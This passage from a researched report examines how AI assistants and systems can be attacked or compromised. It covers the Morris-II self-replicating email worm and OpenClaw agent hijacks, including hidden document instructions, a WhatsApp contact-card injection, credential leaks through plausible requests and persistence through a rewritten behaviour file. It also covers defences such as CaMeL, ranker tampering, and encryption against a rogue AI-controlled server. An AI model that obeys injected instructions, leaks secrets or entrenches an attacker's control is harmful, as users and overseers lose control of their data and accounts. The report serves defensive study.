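3. Bob's mailbox now holds the instruction. When his assistant drafts a reply to someone else, it may retrieve and copy it again.

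The team tested the worm on email assistants they had built, using models of the time such as Gemini Pro and GPT-4. The worm could spread without the user clicking anything when the assistant replied automatically. The team also built a detector that looks for outgoing text that copies incoming text. They reported that the detector caught every worm in their test and raised false alarms in 1.5% of harmless cases.

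Copying once is not enough for an outbreak. Let $n$ be the number of people an infected assistant writes to while it still retrieves the message, $a$ the share of them who use a vulnerable assistant, and $p$ the chance that such an assistant copies the instruction. The average number of new infections from each one is

$$R=n\times a\times p$$

With invented figures of 20 people, a share of 25% and a chance of 10%, $R$ is 0.5 and the worm dies out. If the chance of copying were 40%, $R$ would be 2 and the number of infected mailboxes would at first double with each round. The dominance of a few assistants raises $a$, but it also allows one repair on Microsoft's or Google's servers to protect all of that company's users at once.

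The original worm, Morris-II, has been *shown in the laboratory*. ZombieAgent, a flaw in ChatGPT, brought the threat closer to ordinary users. Radware listed worm-like spread through the inbox among the flaw's possible uses, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. There is no well-documented case of such a worm spreading through real people's inboxes. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) concerns a different danger, a program that uses a language model to break into one computer after another. Such a program needs a weakness in each machine, whereas Morris-II needs only an assistant that reads and writes mail.

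### One agent with many accounts

Copilot and Gemini mostly work within one company's services. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent formerly called Clawdbot, runs on the user's own computer and can connect to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, email and other services at once. It can also run programs and change files. A message on one service can therefore cause an action on another, and the second service will receive the request from a properly connected account.

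In a demonstration, researchers at Zenity Labs took control of an OpenClaw agent that had access to an employee's Slack and Google Workspace accounts. A document with hidden instructions made the agent connect itself to a Telegram bot that the attacker controlled. The attacker could then give the agent orders through Telegram, without the document. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* reports that the researchers also used this access to change the file that defines the agent's behaviour. A scheduled task rewrote the file every two minutes, so the attacker kept control even if someone removed the Telegram connection.

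Imperva, another security company, put an instruction in the name on a WhatsApp contact card. WhatsApp cut the name short on the screen, but OpenClaw passed it to the model in full. In the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro downloaded and ran a script from a remote server. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.4.23 by passing contact details to the model separately, as untrusted data, according to Xakep's *OpenClaw уязвим перед фишинговыми атаками и может разглашать данные* (2026).

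The same article describes a test by Varonis that needed no hidden text. Someone posing as a manager emailed to ask for urgent access to a test system, and the agent sent back the keys to the company's cloud account and databases. It also exported a customer list for someone who said he needed it for a presentation. It did notice a fake login app and a gift-card scam. GPT-5.4 was more cautious than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both failed the tests that relied on a plausible story.

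Users can tell such an agent to accept orders only from certain people, but this works only if the software can reliably verify who is writing. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 35 security advisories about OpenClaw's connections to 15 messaging platforms. In 13 of them, an outsider could get past the list of approved senders because the software checked a detail that people can change, such as a name. Another ten involved missing or faulty checks on whether a message came from the claimed platform. Each additional account a user connects therefore exposes everything else the agent can reach to the weaknesses of that connection.

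*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and Irarrázaval suspects that weaker models would have done worse.

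The inbox in his test was easier to defend than a working one. The assistant had been told never to reveal that file or answer any email, and after about 500 emails it noted that it was probably part of a security exercise. Varonis's agent was supposed to help colleagues, so it could not treat every request for data as an attack. The two results are compatible because current models can often recognise a stranger's crude demand for a secret, but are less reliable when the request looks like their assigned work.

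### Three abilities to keep apart

Most of these thefts needed three things: text from an untrusted person, access to private data, and a way to send something out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025 and advised against giving one agent all three, since any two are much safer. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and private files cannot leak those files if it cannot send anything. If it can send but handles only public information, it has no private data to leak. An assistant that uses private data and sends mail, but never processes outside text, gives strangers no way to instruct it.

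A general mail assistant needs all three, because people want it to read a customer's question, look up the answer and reply. The outgoing channel is also hard to identify. When Aim attacked Copilot, the image in Copilot's answer provided an outgoing channel, but a reasonable engineer might have concluded that there was none because Copilot could not send email by itself.

Keeping private data out of an assistant's context is also difficult. In January 2026 Microsoft discovered that Copilot was summarising drafts and sent mail that customers had labelled confidential, even though their settings should have excluded those messages. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said nobody saw mail they were not already entitled to see. The cause was a coding error rather than an attack, but an assistant with that bug would have had private data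 its administrators thought they had excluded.

The rule also does little to prevent false summaries and hidden messages, which don't require a way to send data, or attacks that open someone's windows, which don't require private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, covers the last case by putting any change to the outside world in the same category as sending data.

### CaMeL

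Some designs let an assistant keep all three abilities but control how data moves between them. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob the restaurant's address from Carol's last email:

1. A *privileged* model, which sees only Alice's request, writes a short program: find Carol's last email, extract the address, send it to Bob.
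2. A *quarantined* model reads Carol's email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, for instance whether Bob is allowed to receive text from Carol's email.

If Carol's email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it cannot add a step to the program. The worst outcome here is that Bob receives a wrong address. Like the approval gate for network agents, this design puts the decision in software that follows fixed rules.

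The main test was AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as removing nearly all prompt injection attacks in that test.

The loss of seven percentage points depends on the choice of tasks. CaMeL has difficulty when the plan depends on the message, as when Alice says, "Do what Carol asks in her email." The privileged model cannot plan this without reading the email, which would let Carol control the plan. The software can ask Alice to approve each uncertain step, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without looking. The policy also covers only the ways of sending data that the developers know about. It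 would have stopped EchoLeak only if they had counted displaying an image as one of them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) extends the design to several agents that work together. If each agent only runs CaMeL separately, untrusted text can still spread through the messages between them, so the new version restricts those messages too. The researchers tested both versions on a set of industrial tasks and on a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo. Neither was reasonably useful until they added an exact description of what every tool returns. CaMeL needs these descriptions because its privileged model has to write the program before any data arrives, whereas an ordinary agent can call a tool and see the result. The researchers consider writing the descriptions a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools. That is realistic for a company that supplies its own mail and calendar,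 but harder for OpenClaw, where users can add tools written by strangers.

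## How much could a compromised ranking system change what people see and think?

Unlike an inbox assistant, which handles mail addressed to its user, a ranking system chooses among strangers' posts, so a compromised one could hide a subject from millions of people without deleting anything. Strong evidence shows that ranking changes what people see. Experiments on whether it changes their opinions have found modest effects in some cases and none in others, and no experiment has measured how a secretly biased feed affects an election result.

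### From 1,700 posts to a few dozen

In the notes to its published code, X (2026) describes how it builds the "For You" feed. Simplified, the process has five steps:

1. *Gather*: the software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches for strangers' posts that resemble what the user has reacted to before.
2. *Filter*: it removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked accounts.
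3. *Predict*: a model estimates how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. X lists 15 reactions, including unwelcome ones such as blocking the author.
4. *Score*: the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts those of strangers' posts.
5. *Order*: it sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones and makes a last check for spam and violence.

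If $P_i$ is the predicted probability of reaction $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, the basic score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_i w_i P_i$$

Weights for likes and replies are positive, and those for blocks and reports are negative.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that an earlier version of X's ranking system started with about 1,700 posts each time a user opened the feed. The average user sees only 20 to 30 posts in the feed per day, according to Social Media Today. Most people therefore won't see a post that falls a few dozen places, although anyone who looks for it will still find it.

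### A hidden multiplier

Suppose a platform counts only likes and replies, and gives a reply ten times the weight of a like:

$$\text{score}=P(\text{like})+10\times P(\text{reply})$$

Post A is a photo of a dog. Post B is Alice's complaint about her local hospital, which fewer people will like but more will answer. For one particular viewer, the model predicts:

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score | Score with a hidden multiplier of 0.7 on B |
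|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

Alice's complaint should come first, but the multiplier puts the dog first. Any multiplier below 0.8 would do the same.

No single user can detect this. The viewer doesn't know the two probabilities, and her feed would differ from her neighbour's even without tampering. Alice notices only that few people answered, and may conclude that nobody cares about the hospital. Outsiders would have to compare many feeds to find the multiplier, as feed audits try to do.

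Multipliers of this size are ordinary parts of a ranker. Bekavac and Mayer found a multiplier of 0.75 in X's code for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow and another of 0.75 for replies. A reply from such an account therefore keeps only $0.75\times0.75=0.5625$ of its score. These are default values that X can change while the system is running, so an insider could change them without editing the published code.

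An attacker could also alter the weights. Alice's post outranks the dog post as long as a reply counts more than five times as much as a like. If the attacker lowered a reply's weight from 10 to 4, the dog post would score 0.14 and Alice's 0.13. This change would push down every post that attracts more replies than likes, and it would look like a product decision. Real weights can be more extreme. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis of Twitter's 2023 release in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, or 150 times if the post's author responded to it.

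Tampering with the first step would leave even less evidence. A post that the software never gathers gets no score, so an investigator who checked every score in the logs would find nothing wrong.

Insiders have overridden rankers before. In January 2023 Forbes reported that TikTok staff could push chosen videos into people's feeds, which they called "heating", and that heated videos made up 1% to 2% of daily views. Some employees had reportedly used it for their own or their spouses' accounts. A month later the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the reach of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts did worse than one by President Biden. Both reports relied partly on unnamed employees, but with that reservation, insider control of a ranker for private ends is *observed in the wild*. Nobody has publicly documented a compromised ranker that secretly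 steered an election, so that attack is *argued only*.

### What language models do in the feed

X's published ranker is based on the design of Grok-1, a language model that xAI released openly. X adapted the design to predict a user's reactions from their past likes, replies and shares, and says it has removed every hand-written feature and most fixed rules. Musk had earlier promised a broader role for Grok, saying it would "literally read every post", as quoted by Social Media Today. Nothing in X's description suggests that a chatbot reads Alice's complaint and decides whether people should see it. Other models in the same release examine content, for example to detect spam or sort posts by subject.

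Facebook is moving the same way. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced in October that users can write what they want to see more or less of, and that large language models now help rank the Feed and short videos in response.

X has published much more about its ranker than its rivals have about theirs. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that in August 2026 X released more ranking code, along with the systems that filter out problematic posts. Users who had posted at least ten times in the past month also got a file showing how the ranking had affected their posts and account. But X produces that file itself, so an insider who added a hidden multiplier might also be able to leave it out of the file.

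As with Grok's published prompts, the public code may not be the code in use. Musk promised in July 2026 to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outside reviewers check it against the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Reviewers would have to repeat this check because rankers change constantly. In October 2026 Musk announced new models that predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not said how much influence the models have.

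Released code can also be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's code of September 2025 backwards from the finished feed and found 13 points where it depended on something X had not published. For example, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero, so the code showed which reactions counted but not how much. Filters removed posts that Grok labelled as spam, but the release did not show how Grok assigned that label. The code also labelled posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label did not affect recommendations. The released code was consistent with that, but Bekavac and Mayer could not tell what unreleased services did with the label. X rewrote the system in January 2026, so some of these gaps may no longer exist.

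Even a complete and honest release of the code could leave bias hidden in the model. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argues in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that political bias no longer has to appear in readable code, because a model trained on reactions can learn that anger keeps people on the platform. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found X's feed wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest. Such bias can arise without an attacker, but it would also make an attack harder to detect, because a model poisoned to favour one party would run on exactly the same code and its bias would look as if it had been learned from users' reactions.

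### Three field experiments

Researchers have tested how changing the order of people's feeds affects their views. None of the experiments involved a compromised ranker, but each changed something that a compromised ranker could change.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users either kept the usual ranked feed or saw the newest posts first. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of political posts by about 15% and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, but made uncivil posts much rarer. People with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms, but their positions on issues, feelings about the other party and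 political knowledge did not change measurably.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on X run without the platform's help. During the 2024 US campaign, 1,256 users installed a browser extension for ten days. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and up for others. Compared with a control group, users who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more rated it about two points colder. The researchers compare this with the change that normally takes about three years in the United States.

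The third experiment took place on X in the summer of 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on current issues. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all such questions, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For the other 3,759, who had started with the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed made no measurable difference to their views. Neither change affected which party people identified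 with or how they felt about the other side.

| Experiment | People and duration | Change to the feed | Effect on views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, 3 months | Ranked to chronological | None measurable |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X, 10 days | Hostile political posts moved up or down | About 2 points out of 100 in feelings about the other party |
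| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X, 7 weeks | Ranking switched on | 0.12 standard deviations to the right on current issues |
| Gauthier and colleagues | The same experiment | Ranking switched off | None measurable |

### Why the results differ

Switching a ranker off doesn't undo what it has already done. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who received the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so those activists would still appear in it. Among participants who let the researchers record their feeds, those who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who had not. Guess and colleagues tested only the switch away from ranking, so they could have missed an effect that had already happened.

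The explanation is plausible but not settled. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average than the others, and they may have differed in ways nobody measured. Adjusting for the known differences did not remove the asymmetry.

The studies also changed the feeds in different ways. Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking, which brought in more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones, and these two changes may have pushed opinion in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to affect hostility, and then asked about hostility. A deliberate attacker's approach would be closer to theirs. X's ordinary ranker favoured conservative posts without concentrating on hostile ones, which may be why it changed opinions on the news but not feelings about the other party.

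Timing also matters. Meta introduced emergency measures around the 2020 election that reduced untrustworthy news in its ranked feed. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that this made the ranked feed look better than it normally was. In 2023, X had a different owner, a different audience and a ranker that showed far fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did.

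### Years of steering and a close election

The longest of these experiments lasted three months. A ranker that leaned the same way for five years could have a much larger effect if small shifts add up, or its effect could level off after a few weeks if people adjust to the biased feed or leave it. A statement from the University of St.Gallen about Gauthier and colleagues' work suggests that party loyalty may take much longer to change than the several weeks an experiment lasts. An experiment could not easily measure the effect of five years of bias, because by then the comparison group's friends, newspapers and politicians would almost certainly have been exposed to the same platform.

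A close election raises a different problem, which is arithmetic. Suppose 30% of voters use a platform and biased ranking makes one in a hundred of them switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the margin changes by

$$2\times0.30\times0.01=0.6\ \text{percentage points}$$

That would decide an election won by half a point. To detect a change of one percentage point in how users vote, at the usual levels of statistical confidence, a simple experiment would need about

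$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.01^2}\approx39{,}000$$

people in each group. Researchers can manage with fewer if they know how each person intended to vote beforehand, but Piccardi's and Gauthier's samples were far below that size. An effect large enough to decide a close election could easily be too small for such experiments to find. The same arithmetic prevents anyone from inferring that such an effect exists.

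### Fooling a ranker from outside

An outsider can influence a feed by giving the ranker false data, without controlling the ranker itself. If thousands of fake accounts like a video, a ranker that is working as designed may predict that real people with similar histories will like it too, and show it to them.

Defence depends on whether the attacker manipulates the ranker from outside or controls it. The operator wants to stop fake accounts and can look for ones that were created together or act in unison. If the attacker controls the ranker, the people or systems that should report the problem may also be under the attacker's control. An insider can also suppress posts quietly or treat chosen users differently, while an outsider mostly has to promote posts. An outsider can suppress posts through mass blocking and reporting, because those reactions count against a post, but this leaves a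 record of the accounts involved.

Outsiders can also influence a ranking system that uses a language model by writing text aimed at the model. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, placed such text on web pages and made the AI search services of Bing and Perplexity more likely to recommend the products described there, so this attack on AI search has been *shown on a deployed product*. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic manuscripts containing hidden instructions that told AI reviewers to praise the work.

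For social feeds, the threat from instructions hidden in posts is *argued only*. X's published ranker learns mainly from users' reactions, so a hidden instruction has little way to influence it, though it might fool the models that label posts as spam. Facebook's new design could be more exposed if its language models compare a user's written request with the text of posts, because whoever writes a post controls its text.

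### Romania's annulled election

The best-known case of suspected outside manipulation is the Romanian presidential election of 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had campaigned largely on TikTok, won the first round on November 24 with about 23% of the vote, though most polls had put him in single figures. On December 6, two days before the run-off was due to end, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

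The court found that someone had manipulated voters and distorted the candidates' equal chances by using digital technology and AI in the campaign without transparency and in breach of electoral law. It also found that the campaign had used undeclared funding and that one candidate had received preferential treatment on social media. Its published decision did not name a foreign state or estimate how many votes had changed.

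Claims about who was responsible came mainly from the intelligence services, whose notes President Klaus Iohannis had declassified on December 4. The domestic service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of them had existed since 2016 but had done little until those two weeks. It also reported that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The domestic service thought the methods pointed to a state, and the foreign intelligence service wrote that Russia was targeting Romania. The notes did not include evidence that outsiders could use to verify who ran the accounts.

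Who was behind the promotion of Georgescu remains disputed. The Romanian investigative site Snoop reported, citing the tax authority, that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping him. If so, at least part of the promotion came from domestic politics. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu with plotting against the constitutional order and described a Russian disinformation campaign. He denied wrongdoing. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone, and noted that it is hard to prove online campaigning changed a result.

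Nobody has shown that anyone tampered with TikTok's ranker. In December 2024 the European Commission began investigating whether TikTok had done enough to limit manipulation of its recommendations by outsiders. Coordinated promotion through many accounts is *observed in the wild*. Its effect on the vote is unknown, and Georgescu may also have gained from anger at the established parties. But Elena Lasconi took second place in the same first round, and so reached the run-off, by fewer than 3,000 votes out of more than nine million, so even a very weak influence could have decided who faced him.

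### Large effects or small ones?

One reason to expect small effects is that votes are hard to change. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, letters and advertising, and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Voters are also influenced by their families, newspapers and long-standing loyalties. The largest of the feed experiments found no change in attitudes, and in Gauthier and colleagues' study Democrats' views hardly changed.

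That evidence counts heavily against the idea that a ranker could reverse a settled majority. It is weaker evidence against the effects of a secret bias. People recognise a canvasser or an advertisement as an attempt to persuade them, and the other side responds with its own, but nobody responds when a ranker secretly hides a post. A ranker could also affect an election without changing anyone's preference, by reminding only one side's supporters to vote.

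On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook put a message at the top of about 60 million people's feeds, encouraging them to vote and showing friends who said they had voted. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond and colleagues (2012) matched users to public voting records and found that people who saw the message were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. They estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly through friends of the people who saw it. Facebook showed the message without regard to party. A compromised ranker could show it mainly to one party's supporters, and each user would see only an ordinary reminder or an ordinary feed.

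Some estimates are much larger. *The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported that biased search results could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The participants used a search engine built for the experiment, and in most of the tests they were judging foreign candidates they knew little about. Real voters get information from many other sources, so the figure is a poor guide to a national election. It is more relevant to subjects on which people have no opinion yet, such as an unknown candidate, a new local dispute or the safety of Alice's hospital. If the ranker hides her complaint and others like it, her neighbours never hear that anyone doubts the hospital is safe, so they don't have to be persuaded that it is.

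A persistent attacker might also be noticed. Someone has to set the multiplier, employees talk, and a feed that becomes dull or obviously partisan loses users. Platformer, for example, learned of the boost to Musk's posts within days. This risk limits crude steering, but it is less of a barrier to slightly biasing a model's training, which few employees would have to know about. Removing the bias later might not restore people's feeds, because people would still follow the accounts it had led them to.

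## What does end-to-end encryption prevent, and what does it leave open?

A ranking system can bury Alice's complaint about the hospital because the platform receives it in readable form. But end-to-end encryption prevents a compromised AI that controls the chat company's server from reading or changing her messages to Bob, as long as each phone has the other's real key. The AI can still hold messages back, record who writes to whom, and try to give the phones false keys.

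### How Alice and Bob agree on a key

When Bob installs the app, his phone creates a pair of linked numbers. The *private key* stays on the phone. The *public key* goes to the company's server, which keeps a directory of everyone's public keys. Alice's phone does the same. The two phones then need a shared secret, even though everything they exchange passes through the server.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in 1976. Everyone knows a prime number $p$ and a smaller number $g$. Alice's private key is $a$, and her public key $A$ is the remainder when $g^a$ is divided by $p$. Bob's keys are $b$ and $B$. Each phone raises the other's public key to the power of its own private key, and both get the same result:

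$$B^a \equiv A^b \equiv g^{ab} \pmod p$$

With $p=23$, $g=5$, $a=6$ and $b=15$, the public keys are 8 and 19, and both phones arrive at 2. The server sees only the public keys. It could work out such small private keys by trial and error, but with numbers as large as those in real apps, no known method lets today's computers do this in a useful time. Signal combines several kinds of key pair, as Signal engineer Yen (2026) notes in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, but the principle is the same.

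### How the phones protect each message

Alice's phone uses the shared secret to produce a key for one message and encrypts the text with it. It also computes an *authentication tag*, a short code that depends on both the encrypted text and a secret key. Bob's phone computes the tag again and compares the two. If the server has changed even one bit, the tags don't match and the app rejects the message. A guess at a 64-bit tag would be right about once in $1.8\times10^{19}$ attempts. A chat server therefore can't change Friday to Saturday unnoticed, the way a call translator can.

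The next message gets a new key. If $C_n$ is a secret that both phones hold and $K_n$ is the key for message $n$, a function $F$ produces the message key and the next secret together:

$$(C_{n+1},K_n)=F(C_n)$$

$F$ is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the phones delete each key after use, so someone who steals today's keys can't decrypt recordings of yesterday's messages. Cryptographers call this *forward secrecy*. The phones also repeat the Diffie-Hellman exchange as the conversation goes back and forth. An intruder who once copied Bob's keys therefore soon loses the ability to read new messages, unless he still has access to the phone or actively interferes with the exchange. This recovery is *post-compromise security*.

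Groups are harder because members join, leave and go offline. IETF's *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (RFC 9420) standardises key management for groups of two to thousands. It arranges members in a tree, so that in a well-filled group of 1,024, a member who changes keys needs to send about 10 encrypted updates instead of 1,023. Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues write in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* that MLS aims to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and forgery and to provide both kinds of recovery from stolen keys. WhatsApp and Signal use an older method for groups, in which each member gives the others a key for reading that member's messages.

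### Eight things a compromised server could try

Suppose an AI has taken over a chat company's server. It has the powers of Dolev and Yao's attacker, who carries every message, and it also controls the directory of public keys.

| The AI tries to | What happens | Effect of end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Read a message | It has only the encrypted text | Prevents it |
| Alter a message | The tag is wrong and Bob's app rejects the message | Prevents it |
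| Forge a message from Alice | It cannot compute a valid tag | Prevents it |
| Replay an old message | Bob's phone has already used and deleted the key | Prevents it |
| Drop a message | Bob never receives it | Does not prevent it, but a gap in the message numbers can reveal it |
| Delay a message | Bob receives a valid message late | Does not touch it |
| Record metadata | It learns who writes to whom, when and how much | Does not touch it |
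| Hand out a false key | Alice encrypts her messages to the attacker | Makes it detectable, if someone checks the keys |

Altering a message therefore has the same effect as dropping it. Alice may notice that the second tick, which confirms delivery to Bob's phone, never appears. But Bob's phone might be off, and a server could fake the confirmation if the app doesn't encrypt that too.

The first four protections depend on the phones having the right keys. If the server can replace those keys unnoticed, it can read and rewrite everything.

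### A false key

Yen describes the attack with a character called Mallory, the traditional name for a malicious party in the middle. When the server itself is compromised, it works like this:

1. Bob's phone asks the server for Alice's public key.
2. The server returns a key of its own.
3. Bob's phone encrypts his message with that key, and the server decrypts it.
4. The server reads the message, changes it if it wants to, encrypts it for Alice's real key and sends it on.

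The server likewise gives Alice's phone a false key for Bob. Both apps show the chat as encrypted, which is true, but the encryption ends at the server. In Yen's example, the server changes the meeting place for coffee.

Yen considers the attack very unlikely at Signal, because it would take an outsider who got past the security of major cloud providers or a privileged insider targeting a particular account. *One Protocol to Rule Them All* (2023) warns that the law might also compel a provider to swap a key. In 2018 two officials of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, proposed something similar, in which the provider would silently add an investigator to a chat. No major messenger's server is publicly known to have given its users false keys, and for a compromised AI the attack is *argued only*.

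### Why few people compare safety numbers

Signal lets users check for false keys with a *safety number* computed from both people's public keys. Alice and Bob meet and compare the numbers on their screens, or scan a code. If the server has swapped a key, the numbers differ.

The feature has existed for years, but "hardly anyone ever used them", according to Adam Boynton of the security company Jamf, whom TechFinitive's *Signal adds automatic key verification to help prevent Person-in-the-Middle attacks* quotes. That is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, but the reasons for it are clear. As Meta (2023) points out, two people have to coordinate the check, and in large groups it becomes impractical. If every pair in a group of 20 wanted to compare numbers, they would need

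$$\frac{20\times19}{2}=190$$

comparisons. The number also changes when someone reinstalls the app, so most warnings are innocent and people learn to ignore them.

Reading a safety number aloud over an ordinary phone call is less safe than it used to be. IBM's demonstration replaced a bank account number in live speech, and the same method could replace the digits of a safety number. An attacker would need to control both the call and the chat server, though, and comparing the numbers in person avoids the problem.

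### A public record of keys

*Key transparency* lets the phones do most of the checking. The provider records every key change in a log that it can add to but not secretly rewrite. Alice's phone looks up her entry from time to time and finds any key it didn't create. When Bob looks up Alice's key, his phone checks it against the same log.

No phone could read the whole log, so the provider adds an index that allows a search by halves. Bob's phone checks whether Alice's entry was already there at the middle of the log, discards the half it doesn't need, and repeats. For a log with a billion entries, this takes about

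$$\log_2(10^9)\approx30$$

steps. Alice's phone follows the same path through the log when it checks her entry, so both phones examine the same records.

A dishonest server might keep two logs and show Alice one with her real key and Bob one with a false key for her. Independent auditors make this difficult because they verify each addition and sign only one version of the log, and the phones accept only signed versions. Signal's outside auditors are Cloudflare and Trail of Bits, and Trail of Bits (2026) counts three auditors in all. The log hides phone numbers and usernames from the auditors. Without auditors, the phones would have to compare logs among themselves. Researchers had designed ways to do that for a similar system for websites, but *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) reported that hardly anyone had deployed them.

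Auditors can't tell whether a new key belongs to Alice. A false key that the server enters correctly will pass the audit, and Bob will trust it until Alice's phone finds it. Even if the server restores the real key before then, the false one remains in the log. Bob's phone can detect the change back when he checks again, but only Alice can tell him whether she really changed phones. Key transparency detects the attack instead of preventing it, possibly after the attacker has read some messages. The risk of detection is still a strong deterrent to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

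It also gives no protection if someone takes over the whole account. SilentAir intercepted login codes sent by text, which suggests one way to do this. An attacker who receives Bob's registration code might register Bob's number on another phone, and the log would then correctly record the attacker's key as the key for Bob's account. An extra PIN on the account can block this attack.

By late 2026 the largest encrypted messengers had some kind of automatic key check. WhatsApp announced key transparency in April 2023. Apple announced iMessage Contact Key Verification in December 2022 and released it a year later. The Verge's *Apple claims a new iMessage can alert you* (2022) describes it as an opt-in feature for people who face "extraordinary digital threats". Messenger followed in November 2025, according to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025). Signal added its check in August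 2026. Signal checks the user's own key entry automatically, but users have to start the check of a contact's key themselves, and they need that contact's phone number. Users who know a contact only by username must still compare safety numbers.

### What delivery receipts give away

End-to-end encryption doesn't hide that Alice wrote to Bob at 23:40. How much the server can record depends on the app's design. WhatsApp's servers hold each group's member list, while Signal stores group membership in a form its servers cannot read. Even a stranger with no access to the server can learn a lot.

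When a message reaches Bob's phone, the app sends back a *delivery receipt*, which produces the second tick. Earlier researchers had used the time a receipt takes to arrive to tell, for instance, whether a phone was in Germany or the United Arab Emirates, but each probe was a message the target could see. In *Careless Whisper*, Gegenhuber, Günther and colleagues (2024) found probes the target never sees. On WhatsApp and Signal, they sent a reaction, such as a thumbs-up, to a message that didn't exist. The phone showed nothing but still returned a receipt. The attacker needed only the target's phone number.

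In the researchers' controlled tests of WhatsApp on an iPhone, receipts took about two seconds with the screen off, one second with it on, and roughly a third of a second with the app open. After the user left the app, the delay stayed at half a second for about 30 seconds, then rose again. On Android phones, the delay also differed between screen on and screen off, but the timings varied by model.

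The researchers then tracked one of their own team on his way to work by sending a probe every two seconds from an account he had never been in contact with. His phone and each linked computer returned separate receipts. These showed his home computer going offline at 19:28, his phone switching from Wi-Fi to the mobile network, a call on the way, and his phone joining the office Wi-Fi at 19:45. When his work laptop came online, the order of its receipts revealed that it was a Mac. He explained the changes afterwards, but a stranger would have had to guess what some of them meant.

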